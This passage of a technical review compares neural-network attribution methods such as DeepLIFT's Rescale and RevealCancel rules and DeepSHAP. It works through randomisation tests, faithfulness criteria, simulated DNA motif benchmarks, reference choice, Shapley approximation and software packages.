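DeepLIFT's full version of the Linear rule separates each unit's difference into a positive and a negative part. Let $m_j^+$ and $m_j^-$ be the multipliers of the two parts of an upper unit $j$. A lower unit whose difference is positive then has the multiplier

$$m = \sum_j \big( w_j^+ m_j^+ + w_j^- m_j^- \big),$$

where $w_j^+$ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and $w_j^-$ is the weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise. Sixt and colleagues attribute DeepLIFT's success to the second term, which lets the negative part of the upper unit influence the positive part of the lower one. To test this, they removed the mixing, so that positive weights handled only positive parts and negative weights only negative parts. The altered method collapsed to a single direction like the others.

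It is unclear how much of the result applies to Rescale, because the paper describes both Rescale and RevealCancel but doesn't state which of them produced the measurements. The experiments used the public deeplift package, but this doesn't identify the rule because the package has several modes. According to its documentation, mirrored at Ecosyste.ms, one mode applies RevealCancel to every layer, and another applies it to dense layers and Rescale to convolutional ones.

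The theorem, however, doesn't apply to pure Rescale, whichever mode they used. Under Rescale the two parts of a unit always have the same multiplier, so $m_j^+ = m_j^- = m_j$. Each term in the sum becomes $(w_j^+ + w_j^-)\,m_j = w_j m_j$, and the separation has no effect. For a network with $n$ layers, the multipliers of the input features are then

$$m = W_1^{\top} D_1\, W_2^{\top} D_2 \cdots W_n^{\top} v_k,$$

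where $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$ and $v_k$ selects the logit to explain. $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix of Rescale ratios, one for each nonlinearity. With ReLUs these ratios lie between 0 and 1. The gradient has the same formula, except that the entries of $D_l$ are exactly 0 or 1. Both methods keep the negative weights, so the matrices in the chain are not non-negative and nothing forces their product towards rank 1.

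Suppose all the Rescale ratios in the two-unit example are 1. Four layers of the original weights then send class 1 to $(4, 0)$ and class 2 to $(0, 4)$, so the classes remain completely separate.

Negative weights don't guarantee that the class is preserved. With weights of 2 and −1 into the first upper unit and −1 and 2 into the second, four layers send the two classes to $(41, -40)$ and $(-40, 41)$. The two heatmaps would be almost exact negatives of each other, which is also a collapse to a single direction. Whether a chain with mixed signs preserves the class therefore depends on the particular weights. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, basic LRP did not collapse, and its chain matches the gradient's. Since Rescale's chain differs from the gradient's only in the sizes of the ratios, this is good indirect evidence that Rescale preserves the class on these networks, but a direct measurement would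 be better.

#### What passing the test means

Failing the randomisation test is serious because a heatmap that stays the same when the last layer changes can't explain that layer's output. Sixt and colleagues suggest that users overlooked the failure partly because most images in the standard data sets contain one kind of object, so a heatmap that covers the object looks right for any class. They add that the failure may matter less in some uses, such as finding the regions of a brain scan that indicate Alzheimer's disease, where local low-level features may be enough.

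Passing, however, is only weak evidence that a method works. The plain gradient passes, although it gives every input of the saturation network a score of zero. A method that produced random noise from the network's weights would also pass. A lower similarity between maps is not a better result, because there is no known amount by which a heatmap should change. For DeepLIFT, the test rules out one specific defect but does not show whether the scores on the trained network are correct.

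Retraining the network gives different results for some of the same methods. Sixt and colleagues cite a test by Hooker and colleagues in which researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels from the images and train a new network on what is left. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than a random choice of pixels. Integrated gradients did so even though it averages ordinary gradients and so avoids the collapse, unlike guided backpropagation, which ignores the later layers.

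### When faithfulness criteria disagree

Disagreements like this also arise in exact calculations, so noisy measurement is not the only possible cause. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a four-feature model in which three common criteria contradict one another.

- Infidelity is the average squared error when the scores predict how the output responds to small or partial changes in the input. In this example, each change removes one feature. Lower is better.
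- Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the top-scoring features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the top-scoring features are removed. Higher is better.

The model outputs 20 when all four features are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the top two features count as top-scoring.

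| Scores | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each row is the best by one criterion. The first set of scores reproduces the four single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But with only its top two features present, the output is just 1. The last set gives the most influential feature a score of only 2, but removing its top two features lowers the output more than removing either of the other pairs.

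None of these sets is complete, because their totals are 18, 10 and 10, while the output changes by 20 from the all-zeros reference. Making them complete doesn't remove the conflict. Adding 0.5 to every score in the first row and 2.5 to every score in the other two brings each total to 20. The top two features stay the same, and infidelity becomes 0.25, 21.75 and 24.25, so each row is still the best by one criterion. The criteria can therefore still conflict when a method guarantees completeness, as Rescale does in networks without products.

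Shanklin and colleagues argue that such criteria test different claims. One can read a set of scores as a prediction of what happens when features are removed, as a list of the features the output depends on, or as a list of features that would be enough to support the output. Faithfulness requires the claim to be true of the model, but it doesn't determine which of these claims to read into the scores.

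Their classification also helps to explain how the image experiments differ. It includes faithfulness correlation, which compares summed scores with changes in output for random sets of a fixed size. Ancona and colleagues measured essentially this correlation. The digit-conversion test is closer to comprehensiveness, because it removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures the effect. Randomising the weights belongs to neither group, because the classification covers only tests that leave the model fixed. RevealCancel's win on MNIST is compatible with Rescale's close agreement with integrated gradients, because the two results concern different properties as well as different rules.

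Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use should determine the criterion. Someone who wants to find and cover the pixels behind a wrong prediction needs a ranking that does well when the top pixels are removed. To report how much a region of an image contributed by adding up its scores, one needs sums that match the effect of removing that region. A good correlation for random pixels scattered over the image doesn't guarantee that match, because neighbouring pixels often carry the same information and the network may respond to them together.

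## Simulated DNA sequences with known motifs

With simulated DNA, the experimenter decides which letters matter, whereas nobody knows in advance which pixels an image classifier should rely on. The experimenter plants known motifs in random sequences and trains a network to detect them. High attribution scores should then fall on the planted letters. Shrikumar and colleagues ran this test in their 2017 paper with the motifs of two regulatory proteins, GATA1 and TAL1.

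### The TAL1–GATA1 simulation

Each background sequence has 200 random letters, with probability 0.3 each for A and T and 0.2 each for C and G. Shrikumar and colleagues inserted up to three copies of each motif at random, non-overlapping positions. They drew each copy from a model giving the probability of each letter at each position, so copies of the same motif can differ. A quarter of the sequences contain both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. SHAP's *DeepExplainer Genomics Example*, a documentation page that reuses the data and the trained network, specifies one to three copies of each motif present.

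The network has two convolutional layers, a pooling layer that averages over all positions, and a fully connected layer. Its three outputs indicate whether both motifs are present, whether GATA1 is present and whether TAL1 is present. The paper numbers these tasks 1 to 3 in one place and 0 to 2 in another. The reference for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients has the background frequencies 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 at every position. For a fair comparison, Shrikumar and colleagues multiplied the plain gradient and the guided-backpropagation signal by the difference from this reference.

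They measured how well a stretch of DNA $s$ matches a motif by its log-odds,

$$L(s) = \sum_j \log \frac{p_j(s_j)}{q(s_j)},$$

where $p_j$ is the motif model's probability for the letter at position $j$ and $q$ is the background probability. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9 at some position, an A there adds $\ln(0.9/0.3)$, about 1.1. A C with a motif probability of 0.02 would subtract 2.3.

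For each test sequence and each motif, they took the five strongest matches and added up the attribution scores of the letters in each. No sequence has more than three planted copies of a motif, so at least two of the five matches are chance resemblances. For TAL1, a good method should satisfy these requirements:

- For the TAL1 output, matches to TAL1 get high scores, and stronger matches get higher scores.
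- For the GATA1 output, matches to TAL1 get low scores.
- For the joint output, matches to both motifs get high scores, which are higher if the sequence contains both motifs than if it contains only one.

The same requirements apply to GATA1 with the names exchanged. A method misses TAL1 if, in a sequence that contains both motifs, a strong TAL1 match (log-odds above 7) gets a total attribution of zero or less for the joint output.

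| Method | Scores as matches get stronger | TAL1 in the joint task |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation×input | Jump near log-odds 7, then nearly flat | No misses, but no extra credit when GATA1 is also present |
| Gradient×input | Jump near log-odds 7, then nearly flat | Occasional misses |
| Integrated gradients | Gradual rise | Occasional misses |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale everywhere | Gradual rise | Occasional misses |
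| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel everywhere | Gradual rise | No misses, but noisy scores |
| DeepLIFT, mixed | Gradual rise | No misses, less noise |

The mixed version uses Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the fully connected layer. Guided backpropagation×input also gave TAL1 positive scores for the GATA1 output, where TAL1 is irrelevant.

Shrikumar and colleagues counted the misses but judged the other properties by eye, from scatter plots for one trained network. The joint task also suits RevealCancel, which they designed to reveal dependencies between inputs.

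### Weak matches and noise

A small example shows how the jump near log-odds 7 could arise. Suppose a convolutional filter detects CAGATG, the core of the TAL1 motif. It adds 2 for each correct letter, subtracts 1 for each wrong one, and has a bias of −8. On the background-frequency reference, each C or G position contributes $0.2 \cdot 2 - 0.8 = -0.4$, and each A or T position contributes $0.3 \cdot 2 - 0.7 = -0.1$. The motif has three positions of each kind, so the ReLU's input on the reference is $-1.5 - 8 = -9.5$ and its output is 0.

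| Letters | Filter output | Gradient×input | Rescale | RevealCancel, positive and negative parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGATG | 4 | 13.5 | 4 | 4 and 0 |
| CAGTTG | 1 | 10.5 | 1 | 1.65 and −0.65 |
| CAGTTC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 and −0.25 |

One of the paper's example sequences contains CAGTTG by chance. The filter responds to CAGTTG a quarter as strongly as to CAGATG, but methods with the threshold problem can give such a weak match too much credit. Gradient×input gives CAGTTG 78 per cent of CAGATG's score, while Rescale gives it exactly a quarter, matching the filter's response.

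The last row shows the noise that RevealCancel can add when a filter doesn't fire. The filter's input for CAGTTC is −2, but the positive contributions alone would have raised it from −9.5 to 0.5, so RevealCancel assigns 0.25 to the positive contributions and −0.25 to the negative ones. These sum to zero at the filter, but individual letters still get nonzero scores, and later layers may have different multipliers for the two parts. Random DNA contains many near matches like this one, so using Rescale in the convolutional layers removes a lot of noise.

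### Why Rescale can miss TAL1

The fully connected layer combines evidence for the two motifs, and there a cancellation can be informative. Let $t$ be the pooled evidence for TAL1 and $g$ the pooled evidence for GATA1, both zero on the reference. A network could compute the joint logit with a variant of the minimum network:

$$y = t - 1.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - g).$$

TAL1 alone, with $t = 3$ and $g = 0$, gives $y = -0.6$, so it counts as slight evidence against the presence of both motifs. If GATA1 is also present, with $g = 2$, the logit rises to 1.8. The ReLU's Rescale multiplier is 1 in both cases, so TAL1's score is always $3 \cdot (1 - 1.2) = -0.6$. GATA1 scores 2.4 in the sequence with both motifs. Gradient×input and integrated gradients give the same scores as Rescale here, and all three methods sometimes missed TAL1 in the experiment.

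RevealCancel also gives TAL1 −0.6 when it is alone. With both motifs present, the ReLU receives contributions of +3 and −2, and the averaging formula assigns them 2 and −1. TAL1's score becomes $3 - 1.2 \cdot 2 = 0.6$ and GATA1's becomes 1.2. TAL1's score is now positive when both motifs are present and higher than when TAL1 is alone, as the joint task requires.

Shrikumar and colleagues didn't trace the misses in the trained network to particular units, so this is only a possible mechanism. But they found that using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer alone corrected the misses, which suggests that the misses came from how that layer combines the motifs.

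The mixed version became the deeplift package's default for genomics, called "GenomicsDefault" in the documentation at Ecosyste.ms. It is not better for every network, since RevealCancel did better without Rescale on MNIST.

RevealCancel's scores also fell into tiers, because the contribution from a motif's presence is divided among its copies. If three equal copies share a contribution of 6, each gets 2, while a single copy would get all 6. Two equally strong matches can therefore have different scores depending on what else is in the sequence, so scores track match strength less closely than the requirements suggest.

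### Does the network use the planted rule?

The simulation can expose clear failures. If a network reliably detects TAL1 but a method gives no credit to strong TAL1 matches, the method has missed something the network uses. But planted motifs are only an indirect test of faithfulness, because the experimenter knows how the labels were generated but not what the network learned.

Motifs can also appear in the background by chance. GATA has a probability of $0.2 \cdot 0.3^3 = 0.0054$ at any given position, so it occurs about once per 200-letter background sequence. Shrikumar and colleagues report that in the simpler simulation in their 2016 preprint, most misclassifications occurred when one of the patterns arose by chance in the background. A high score on such a copy would correctly explain the network's mistake, even though the copy was not planted. The 2017 comparison partly allows for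 this, since it plots scores against match strength for both planted and chance matches.

A network that has learned a different rule is a more serious problem. Suppose that, on the joint task, it adds up the copies of both motifs and predicts a positive when the total is at least four. No sequence with only one motif has that many. If one, two and three copies are equally likely, and the two motifs' numbers are independent, two thirds of the sequences with both motifs have at least four copies in total. This rule would then be correct for about 92 per cent of all sequences. But a TAL1 copy adds as much to the count when GATA1 is absent as when it is present. An attribution method that accurately reflected this could fail the requirement that TAL1 score higher when GATA1 is present.

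One can test for shortcuts by changing the sequences and observing the model's output. Ferenc, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *inMOTIFin*, present a simulator that can insert motif copies into chosen backgrounds or mask existing ones. They illustrate it with a simple model for GATA and TAL motifs, whose output changes differently depending on which motif they insert. They don't rank attribution methods. For the joint task, one would insert TAL1 into sequences with and without GATA1 and compare the changes in output.

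Another option is to compare the scores with Shapley values computed from the trained network, which don't depend on the planted rule. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, made this comparison on three data sets and report that their own approximation came significantly closer to the Shapley values than existing methods. They also explain that RevealCancel can only approximate Shapley values because it treats each layer separately and combines the layers with a chain rule that Shapley values don't generally obey. The comparison is informative only for readers who accept Shapley values as the right target.

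### Simulations closer to real regulatory DNA

In real regulatory DNA, proteins often bind together, and the motifs of activating proteins tend to lie near the centre of a regulatory element. The TAL1–GATA1 simulation, however, scatters its motifs uniformly. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, constructed five data sets that preserve more of the natural arrangement. Shrikumar and Kundaje also created DeepLIFT, so the benchmark isn't independent.

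The positive examples start from real 400-letter sequences that are accessible to proteins in one of five human cell types. A motif-finding program identified motifs common in these sequences. Each sequence was then shuffled in a way that preserved its counts of neighbouring letter pairs, and the motif copies were put back in their original places. The shuffling scrambles any motif that the program overlooked. The negative examples use motif copies from regions accessible only in other cell types, placed in shuffled backgrounds from the positive set. Both classes therefore contain motifs, and a network has to learn from their positions and combinations as well as their presence.

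Prakash and colleagues fine-tuned two published networks, DeepSEA Beluga and Basset, for each cell type. The areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.795 to 0.845 for Beluga and from 0.767 to 0.806 for Basset. The researchers then compared 19 attribution algorithms, including some for a support vector machine, on 10,000 sequences per cell type. For each sequence, they ranked the positions by the absolute value of their scores and measured how well the ranking separated positions inside motifs from those outside.

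DeepLIFT tended to do best, followed by in silico mutagenesis. Using Rescale throughout the network worked about as well as the mixed version, which had a slight advantage on the Basset-based networks. This is reassuring for users of packages that offer only Rescale. The choice of reference made a larger difference than the choice of rule, and using several shuffled sequences worked better than using a single fixed reference.

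Ranking by absolute size may hide part of RevealCancel's advantage. In the joint-logit example, Rescale gives TAL1 a score of −0.6 and RevealCancel gives it 0.6. The 2017 test counts the negative score as a miss, but a ranking by absolute size treats the two scores the same. The labels here also don't strictly require two particular motifs, so the fully connected layers may have fewer of the dependencies that RevealCancel reveals.

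Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient×input. Using 20 steps instead of 10 hardly changed its results, so coarse integration was probably not the cause. Prakash and colleagues suspect the cause is the integration path, which passes through sequences with fractional letters that the networks never saw in training. They found that the logit didn't move smoothly along the path from its reference value to its actual value, and sometimes moved further from the actual value.

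The more realistic data also gave different results for methods based on GradCAM, which weights each convolutional channel by its average gradient over all positions. One such method had done well in an earlier simulation with a single TAL1 motif, but on the new data GradCAM-based methods did poorly, especially with the Beluga architecture. Prakash and colleagues suggest that individual first-layer filters in the earlier simulation could recognise the whole six-letter TAL1 core, so the network didn't have to combine several filters. The 2017 simulation uses the same motif, so its results may also be a poor guide to networks that assemble a motif over several layers.

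Prakash and colleagues were surprised that in silico mutagenesis ranked below DeepLIFT, since mutagenesis directly measures how the network responds to a mutation. They offer two explanations. Mutating one letter may not be enough to disrupt a motif, which would make the mutation scores too low. Alternatively, some of the supposed ground-truth motifs may have no effect in their context, and mutagenesis correctly gives them low scores. Part of DeepLIFT's lead would then come from crediting motifs that the network ignores. They propose mutating a sliding window of several letters at a time. If that closed the gap, the first explanation would be more likely.

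## Averaging over many references: DeepSHAP

A DeepLIFT score is a multiplier times a feature's difference from its reference value, so under Rescale a feature that equals its reference value always scores zero, however much the network depends on it. For example, the one-pixel network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ detects darkness, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A black pixel gives an output of 1. With a white reference, the pixel is 1 below its reference value and the output is 1 above its own, so the pixel scores 1. With a black reference, neither the pixel nor the output differs from its reference value, so the pixel scores 0. Both scores satisfy completeness because each equals the output's difference from its reference value.

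The same thing happens in trained networks. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 75.56 per cent accuracy and scored images first with an all-black reference, then by averaging over 1,000 random training images as references. They grouped pixels by brightness and added up the absolute scores in each group. Dark pixels received little of the total with the black reference, even though the images contained many of them, but a large share with the 1,000 references. Integrated gradients showed the same bias with a black reference.

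The zero for exactly black pixels follows from the formula, so the experiment mainly shows that nearly black pixels are affected too. It doesn't show that the averaged scores are correct. Chen and colleagues call them more sensible because dark regions that look important now get credit.

### Deciding what to compare with

Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a reference based on what one wants to measure differences against. Their black background for MNIST suits questions about which strokes mattered, but not about the empty middle of a zero.

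For DNA, the reference can be background letter frequencies or shuffled copies of the sequence. Using background frequencies shows how the sequence differs from typical DNA, while using shuffled copies shows what the order of its letters contributes. Suppose a model counts the Cs and Gs in a ten-letter sequence that has eight of them. If C and G together make up 40 per cent of the background, the model outputs 8 for the sequence and 4 for the frequency reference, so the scores add up to 4. Every shuffled copy also has eight Cs and Gs, so the output doesn't change. Averaged over many shuffles, each C or G scores 0.2 and each of the other two letters scores −0.8, so the scores add up to zero.

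A plain shuffle preserves the number of each letter but changes which letters are neighbours. A dinucleotide shuffle also preserves the count of every ordered pair of neighbours. It rearranges the pairs so that each one still starts with the letter that ended the previous one. For example, GATACA contains the pairs GA, AT, TA, AC and CA. GACATA contains the same five pairs but not the GATA motif. A plain shuffle could produce AAAGTC, which shares no pair with the original.

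Pairs matter because the letters in DNA don't occur independently. In mammals, C comes directly before G much less often than their individual frequencies would predict. A plain shuffle would add many CG pairs, and a network that responds to them would give unusual outputs on the references. The dinucleotide shuffle avoids this, but it can't remove every pattern. ATATATAT has only one arrangement with its pair counts, so every shuffled copy is identical to the original and all its scores are zero, even if the network responds strongly to such repeats. The usual algorithm also keeps the first and last letters in place, so those two positions always score zero.

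The same question comes up with medical data. Chen and colleagues trained a network on NHANES I, a US health survey, to predict death within fifteen years, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with the whole survey population, his age and sex dominated the explanation. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. The second comparison is probably more useful, because an epidemiologist would rarely compare him with a population that includes many young women.

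To choose such groups automatically, they clustered the survey participants by age and sex and used the cluster nearest to the person as the references. In a deletion test on older men, these references did much better than references from the general population. However, the test replaced deleted features with their averages for older men, so it made the same comparison that the clustered references were meant to make. Later measurements on the VMamba image classifier also address how sensitive scores are to the choice of reference.

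### Averaging the scores

DeepSHAP combines several references as follows.

1. Choose $K$ references $\bar x^{(1)}, \dots, \bar x^{(K)}$, for example random training inputs or shuffled copies of the sequence.
2. Compute a full set of DeepLIFT scores $C_i^{(k)}$ against each reference separately.
3. Average each feature's $K$ scores.

For each reference, completeness guarantees that the scores add up to $S(x) - S(\bar x^{(k)})$. Exchanging the two sums gives the total for the averaged scores:

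$$\sum_i \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K C_i^{(k)} = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K \big[S(x) - S(\bar x^{(k)})\big] = S(x) - \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K S(\bar x^{(k)}).$$

The scores therefore explain the difference between the output and the mean output on the references.

This is different from averaging the references first and using the result as a single reference. In the threshold network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 12$, references of 0 and 11 give scores of 2 and 1, so the average score is 1.5. The average reference is 5.5, where the output is 0, so it gives a score of 2. The two procedures are guaranteed to agree only when the model is linear.

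According to *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019), DeepSHAP as Lundberg and Lee first described it in 2017 used a single reference, the average input. The 2019 paper instead computed scores against many references and averaged them, which Shrikumar and colleagues had already recommended as a practical measure. For DNA, the background-frequency reference is an average input, because averaging many background sequences gives those frequencies at every position. Each position then holds fractions of several letters, whereas a shuffled copy of the sequence has one whole letter at each position.

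Each additional reference adds computing time, so users have to use a sample. The studies in this section used between 20 and 1,000 references. With random references, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of references, so halving the error takes four times as many references.

### The Shapley claim

The Shapley values that DeepSHAP approximates extend the earlier definition of $v(A)$ from one reference to many, by averaging the output over all of them:

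$$v(A) = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K S\big(x_A,\, \bar x^{(k)}_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

A Shapley value is a weighted sum of such outputs, so the Shapley value for the average is the average of the $K$ single-reference Shapley values. Chen and colleagues proved this in 2019 to justify averaging the scores. Averaging therefore adds no error beyond that of sampling the references. The remaining error comes from step 2, because DeepLIFT scores are generally not Shapley values.

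Rescale can differ from the Shapley values even at a single unit. It divides the unit's change in output among the features in proportion to their terms in the weighted sum. This division is guaranteed to match the Shapley values only if the ReLU acts as a linear function on every mixture of actual and reference values, and Rescale uses only two of those mixtures, the one with all actual values and the one with all reference values.

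The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 100)$ outputs 100 at the reference (0, 0) and 200 at the input (600, −500). The unit is active at both points, so the Rescale multiplier is 1 and the scores are 600 and −500. But if only $x_2$ changes, the sum falls to −400 and the unit switches off, so $x_2$ lowers the output by 100 instead of 500. Averaging each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs can change gives Shapley values of 400 and −300. RevealCancel gives the same values here, because one term is positive and the other negative.

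In 2019, Chen and colleagues tested this kind of unit with four inputs on 100 random examples and compared the attributions with the exact Shapley values. A variant of RevealCancel came much closer to those values than Rescale did, and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel.

The minimum network at (5, 3) shows the same error. Rescale gives attributions of 0 and 3, while the Shapley values are both 1.5. In deeper networks, the chain rule between layers adds a further error.

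*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classes DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased estimators. Averaging over more references reduces the sampling error but not the bias. DASP, an approximation by Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, is less biased, but it supports fewer types of layer and needs many more model evaluations. ShapNets make Shapley values easier to compute by restricting the network's architecture.

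Even exact Shapley values would depend on the definition of a "missing" feature. The simpler definition fills in missing features with values from a reference, but mixing one person's age with another's blood pressure can produce a patient who couldn't exist. DeepSHAP never runs the network on such mixtures, but the values it approximates depend on them. One can instead average only over people who share the known features, which requires a model of how all the features vary together. Chen and colleagues chose the simpler definition partly to avoid needing this model, and they suggest that references from a similar group may reduce the number of unrealistic mixtures.

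### A series of models

Chen and colleagues (2021) extend the Rescale idea to chains of separate models. Suppose a bank's model uses a credit score that another company's model produces. An applicant's credit score is 100 points above the reference, and the bank attributes 0.3 of its model's output to that difference, so the multiplier is 0.003 per point. If the credit company attributes 60 of the 100 points to a clean payment record, the record contributes $60 \cdot 0.003 = 0.18$ to the output of the bank's model. The two companies have to use the same reference applicants, but they can keep their models private.

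A simulation of this arrangement divided 22 features from real credit data among a fraud model, a credit model and a bank model. When the five most important features were removed, DeepSHAP did about as well as the best sampling methods, and it was several orders of magnitude faster. In another test, a convolutional network passed its features to a set of decision trees that recognised handwritten zeros. When the top tenth of the pixels were removed, DeepSHAP did better than LIME and KernelSHAP and as well as IME, in about a tenth of the computing time or less. (LIME fits a simple model around each input, while KernelSHAP and IME estimate Shapley values by sampling.) DeepSHAP also gave credit to the empty centre of the zero.

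These results are evidence that the method is fast and can find influential features. They are weaker evidence that its attributions approximate Shapley values, because deletion tests don't measure that. They also don't isolate the Rescale rule, since Chen and colleagues used exact or tree-specific methods for the parts that weren't neural networks. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend interpretable models or methods with stronger guarantees where feasible. The published version, *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (2022), calls the extended method G-DeepSHAP.

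### Fifty references on brain scans

*Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2023) compared DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and seven other methods. The networks took a three-dimensional map of brain activity and predicted what the person was doing or experiencing. One data set covered 58 people who felt heat or thought about a romantic rejection. A second covered 44 people who moved a hand, a foot or the tongue, and a third covered 44 people who looked at pictures of faces, places, tools and body parts.

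For each data set, Thomas and colleagues trained ten copies of a convolutional network with three or four convolutional layers, and tested them on people whose scans they had held out. Average accuracies were 89.3, 96.2 and 77.8 per cent. DeepSHAP used 50 random scans as references. To test faithfulness, they set voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) to zero, highest-scoring first, until accuracy fell to chance. A method counted as more faithful the earlier this happened. They also compared the maps with a standard statistical analysis of the scans and with a meta-analysis of published brain research, and checked how much the maps changed when they shuffled the training labels or randomised the network's weights.

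| Test | DeepLIFT | DeepSHAP | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the voxels the network needs | Well | Well | Less well |
| Agrees with other evidence about the brain | Less well | Less well | Well |
| Map changes when the labels are shuffled | Less | More | More |
| Map changes when the weights are random | Less | More | More |

The first two rows are compatible because neighbouring voxels carry much the same information. A network may need only some of them, and a faithful map then leaves out others that are associated with the mental state. For faces, DeepSHAP highlighted only a small part of the brain area known to respond to them.

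DeepSHAP's advantage in the last two rows is harder to interpret. "Less" is relative, and plain DeepLIFT's maps still changed. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022), used different network configurations and concluded that DeepLIFT did well in both checks.

One possible explanation, which Thomas and colleagues didn't test, is the factor $x_i - \bar x_i$. With one fixed reference, it imprints the scan on every map in the same way, whatever the weights are. Averaging over fifty references makes that imprint less uniform. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient×input also have the input as a factor, and they too did worse in these checks than DeepSHAP and the plain gradient.

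Guided backpropagation passed Thomas and colleagues' weight check, although it had failed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. Thomas and colleagues randomised every layer at once, so a method that ignores the later layers can pass by responding to the earlier ones. This makes their check less demanding than the layer-by-layer version that Sixt and colleagues used.

Thomas and colleagues recommend DeepSHAP for understanding a network's decisions, or plain DeepLIFT where 50 references require too much computation. They recommend the gradient methods for studying the brain itself. DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT both did well on the faithfulness test, so it showed no general advantage for averaging.

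### Four implementations

The original deeplift package works with old versions of Keras and TensorFlow. DeepExplainer, part of the SHAP library, supports TensorFlow and PyTorch, while Captum supports only PyTorch. The innsight package runs in R and accepts models from R's torch, keras and neuralnet packages.

| Package | Rule at nonlinearities | Max pooling | Unsupported operations |
|---|---|---|---|
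| deeplift | Rescale, RevealCancel or a mixture | Ordinary gradient | The model doesn't convert |
| DeepExplainer | Rescale | A rise goes to the largest unit on the input, a fall to the largest on the reference | In PyTorch, a warning and the ordinary gradient |
| Captum | Rescale | Same as DeepExplainer | Ordinary gradient |
| innsight | Rescale by default, RevealCancel as an option | Largest unit takes all, or the whole window shares | The model doesn't convert |

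The last column reflects two software designs. The deeplift and innsight packages rebuild the trained network from layers for which they have rules, so they can't handle a network containing any other layer. DeepExplainer and Captum leave the network as it is and replace the gradient at the operations they support. This makes them more flexible, but an unsupported operation can pass back an ordinary gradient in the middle of a DeepLIFT calculation. Thomas and colleagues noted in 2023 that Captum supported only a limited number of activation functions, and suggested integrated gradients for networks that use others.

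DeepExplainer, Captum and innsight can all average over references. By default, innsight uses at most 100 references, so if the user supplies a larger data set, the scores are relative to the mean output on a sample of 100.

Users can catch many of these problems with a completeness check, which compares the sum of the scores with the output minus the mean reference output. If a package fell back on the ordinary gradient in the saturation network at (1, 1), the scores would add up to 0 while the output changed by 1. DeepExplainer runs such a check by default, Captum can return the discrepancy along with the scores, and innsight prints both numbers on its plots. In an example from Koenen and Wright, a network predicts 2,994 bicycle rentals for a cold day. The DeepSHAP scores add up to −1,416, which matches this prediction minus the mean prediction on the references.

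The scores can have the right total and still be divided wrongly among the features, as in the minimum network. Averaging can also hide errors in the total. If the scores add up to 3 too much for one reference and 3 too little for another, the averaged scores still have the right total, so it is safer to check each reference separately.

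## Trained models of regulatory DNA

Real regulatory DNA has no planted motifs, so researchers have no ground truth for checking the attribution scores of a network trained on it. They can instead compare the scores with known motifs, laboratory measurements, or the network's response to altered sequences. Only the last comparison directly tests whether the scores are faithful to the network. The other two also depend on whether the network has learned the right biology, so faithful scores can conflict with established biology, and unfaithful scores can happen to match it.

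### MPRA-DragoNN and the redundancy argument

A massively parallel reporter assay places many thousands of short DNA fragments beside a reporter gene, puts them into cells, and counts the RNA that the gene produces with each fragment. In *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* (2019), Movva, Greenside and colleagues trained a convolutional network, MPRA-DragoNN, on about 457,000 such fragments, each 145 letters long. The network predicts a fragment's activity in two human cell lines, K562 (from a leukaemia) and HepG2 (from a liver cancer), with a weak and a strong promoter in each.

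The model's accuracy was modest. On a held-out chromosome, the rank correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.28 in K562 cells with the weak promoter, and lower in the other three conditions. But the assay is noisy, and 0.28 is 61 per cent of the correlation between repeats of the same measurement.

Movva and colleagues, who include all three 2017 DeepLIFT authors, preferred DeepLIFT to in silico mutagenesis for explaining the predictions. One reason was that mutagenesis needs 435 extra forward passes per fragment. The other was saturation, because mutagenesis detects neither of two neighbouring motifs if either one is enough to drive the gene.

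The redundancy argument is correct, but it doesn't make the mutagenesis score of zero wrong. A geneticist who wants to know the effect of a single mutation needs that zero, while someone looking for binding sites needs both motifs to score highly. DeepLIFT has a limitation too. When both motifs are present, it gives them the same scores whether the network requires both or only one. Let $i_1$ and $i_2$ be 1 when a motif is present and 0 when it is absent, with (0, 0) as the reference. The saturation network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$ outputs 1 if at least one motif is present, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 + i_2 - 1)$ outputs 1 only if both are.

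| | Either motif is enough | Both motifs are necessary |
|---|---|---|
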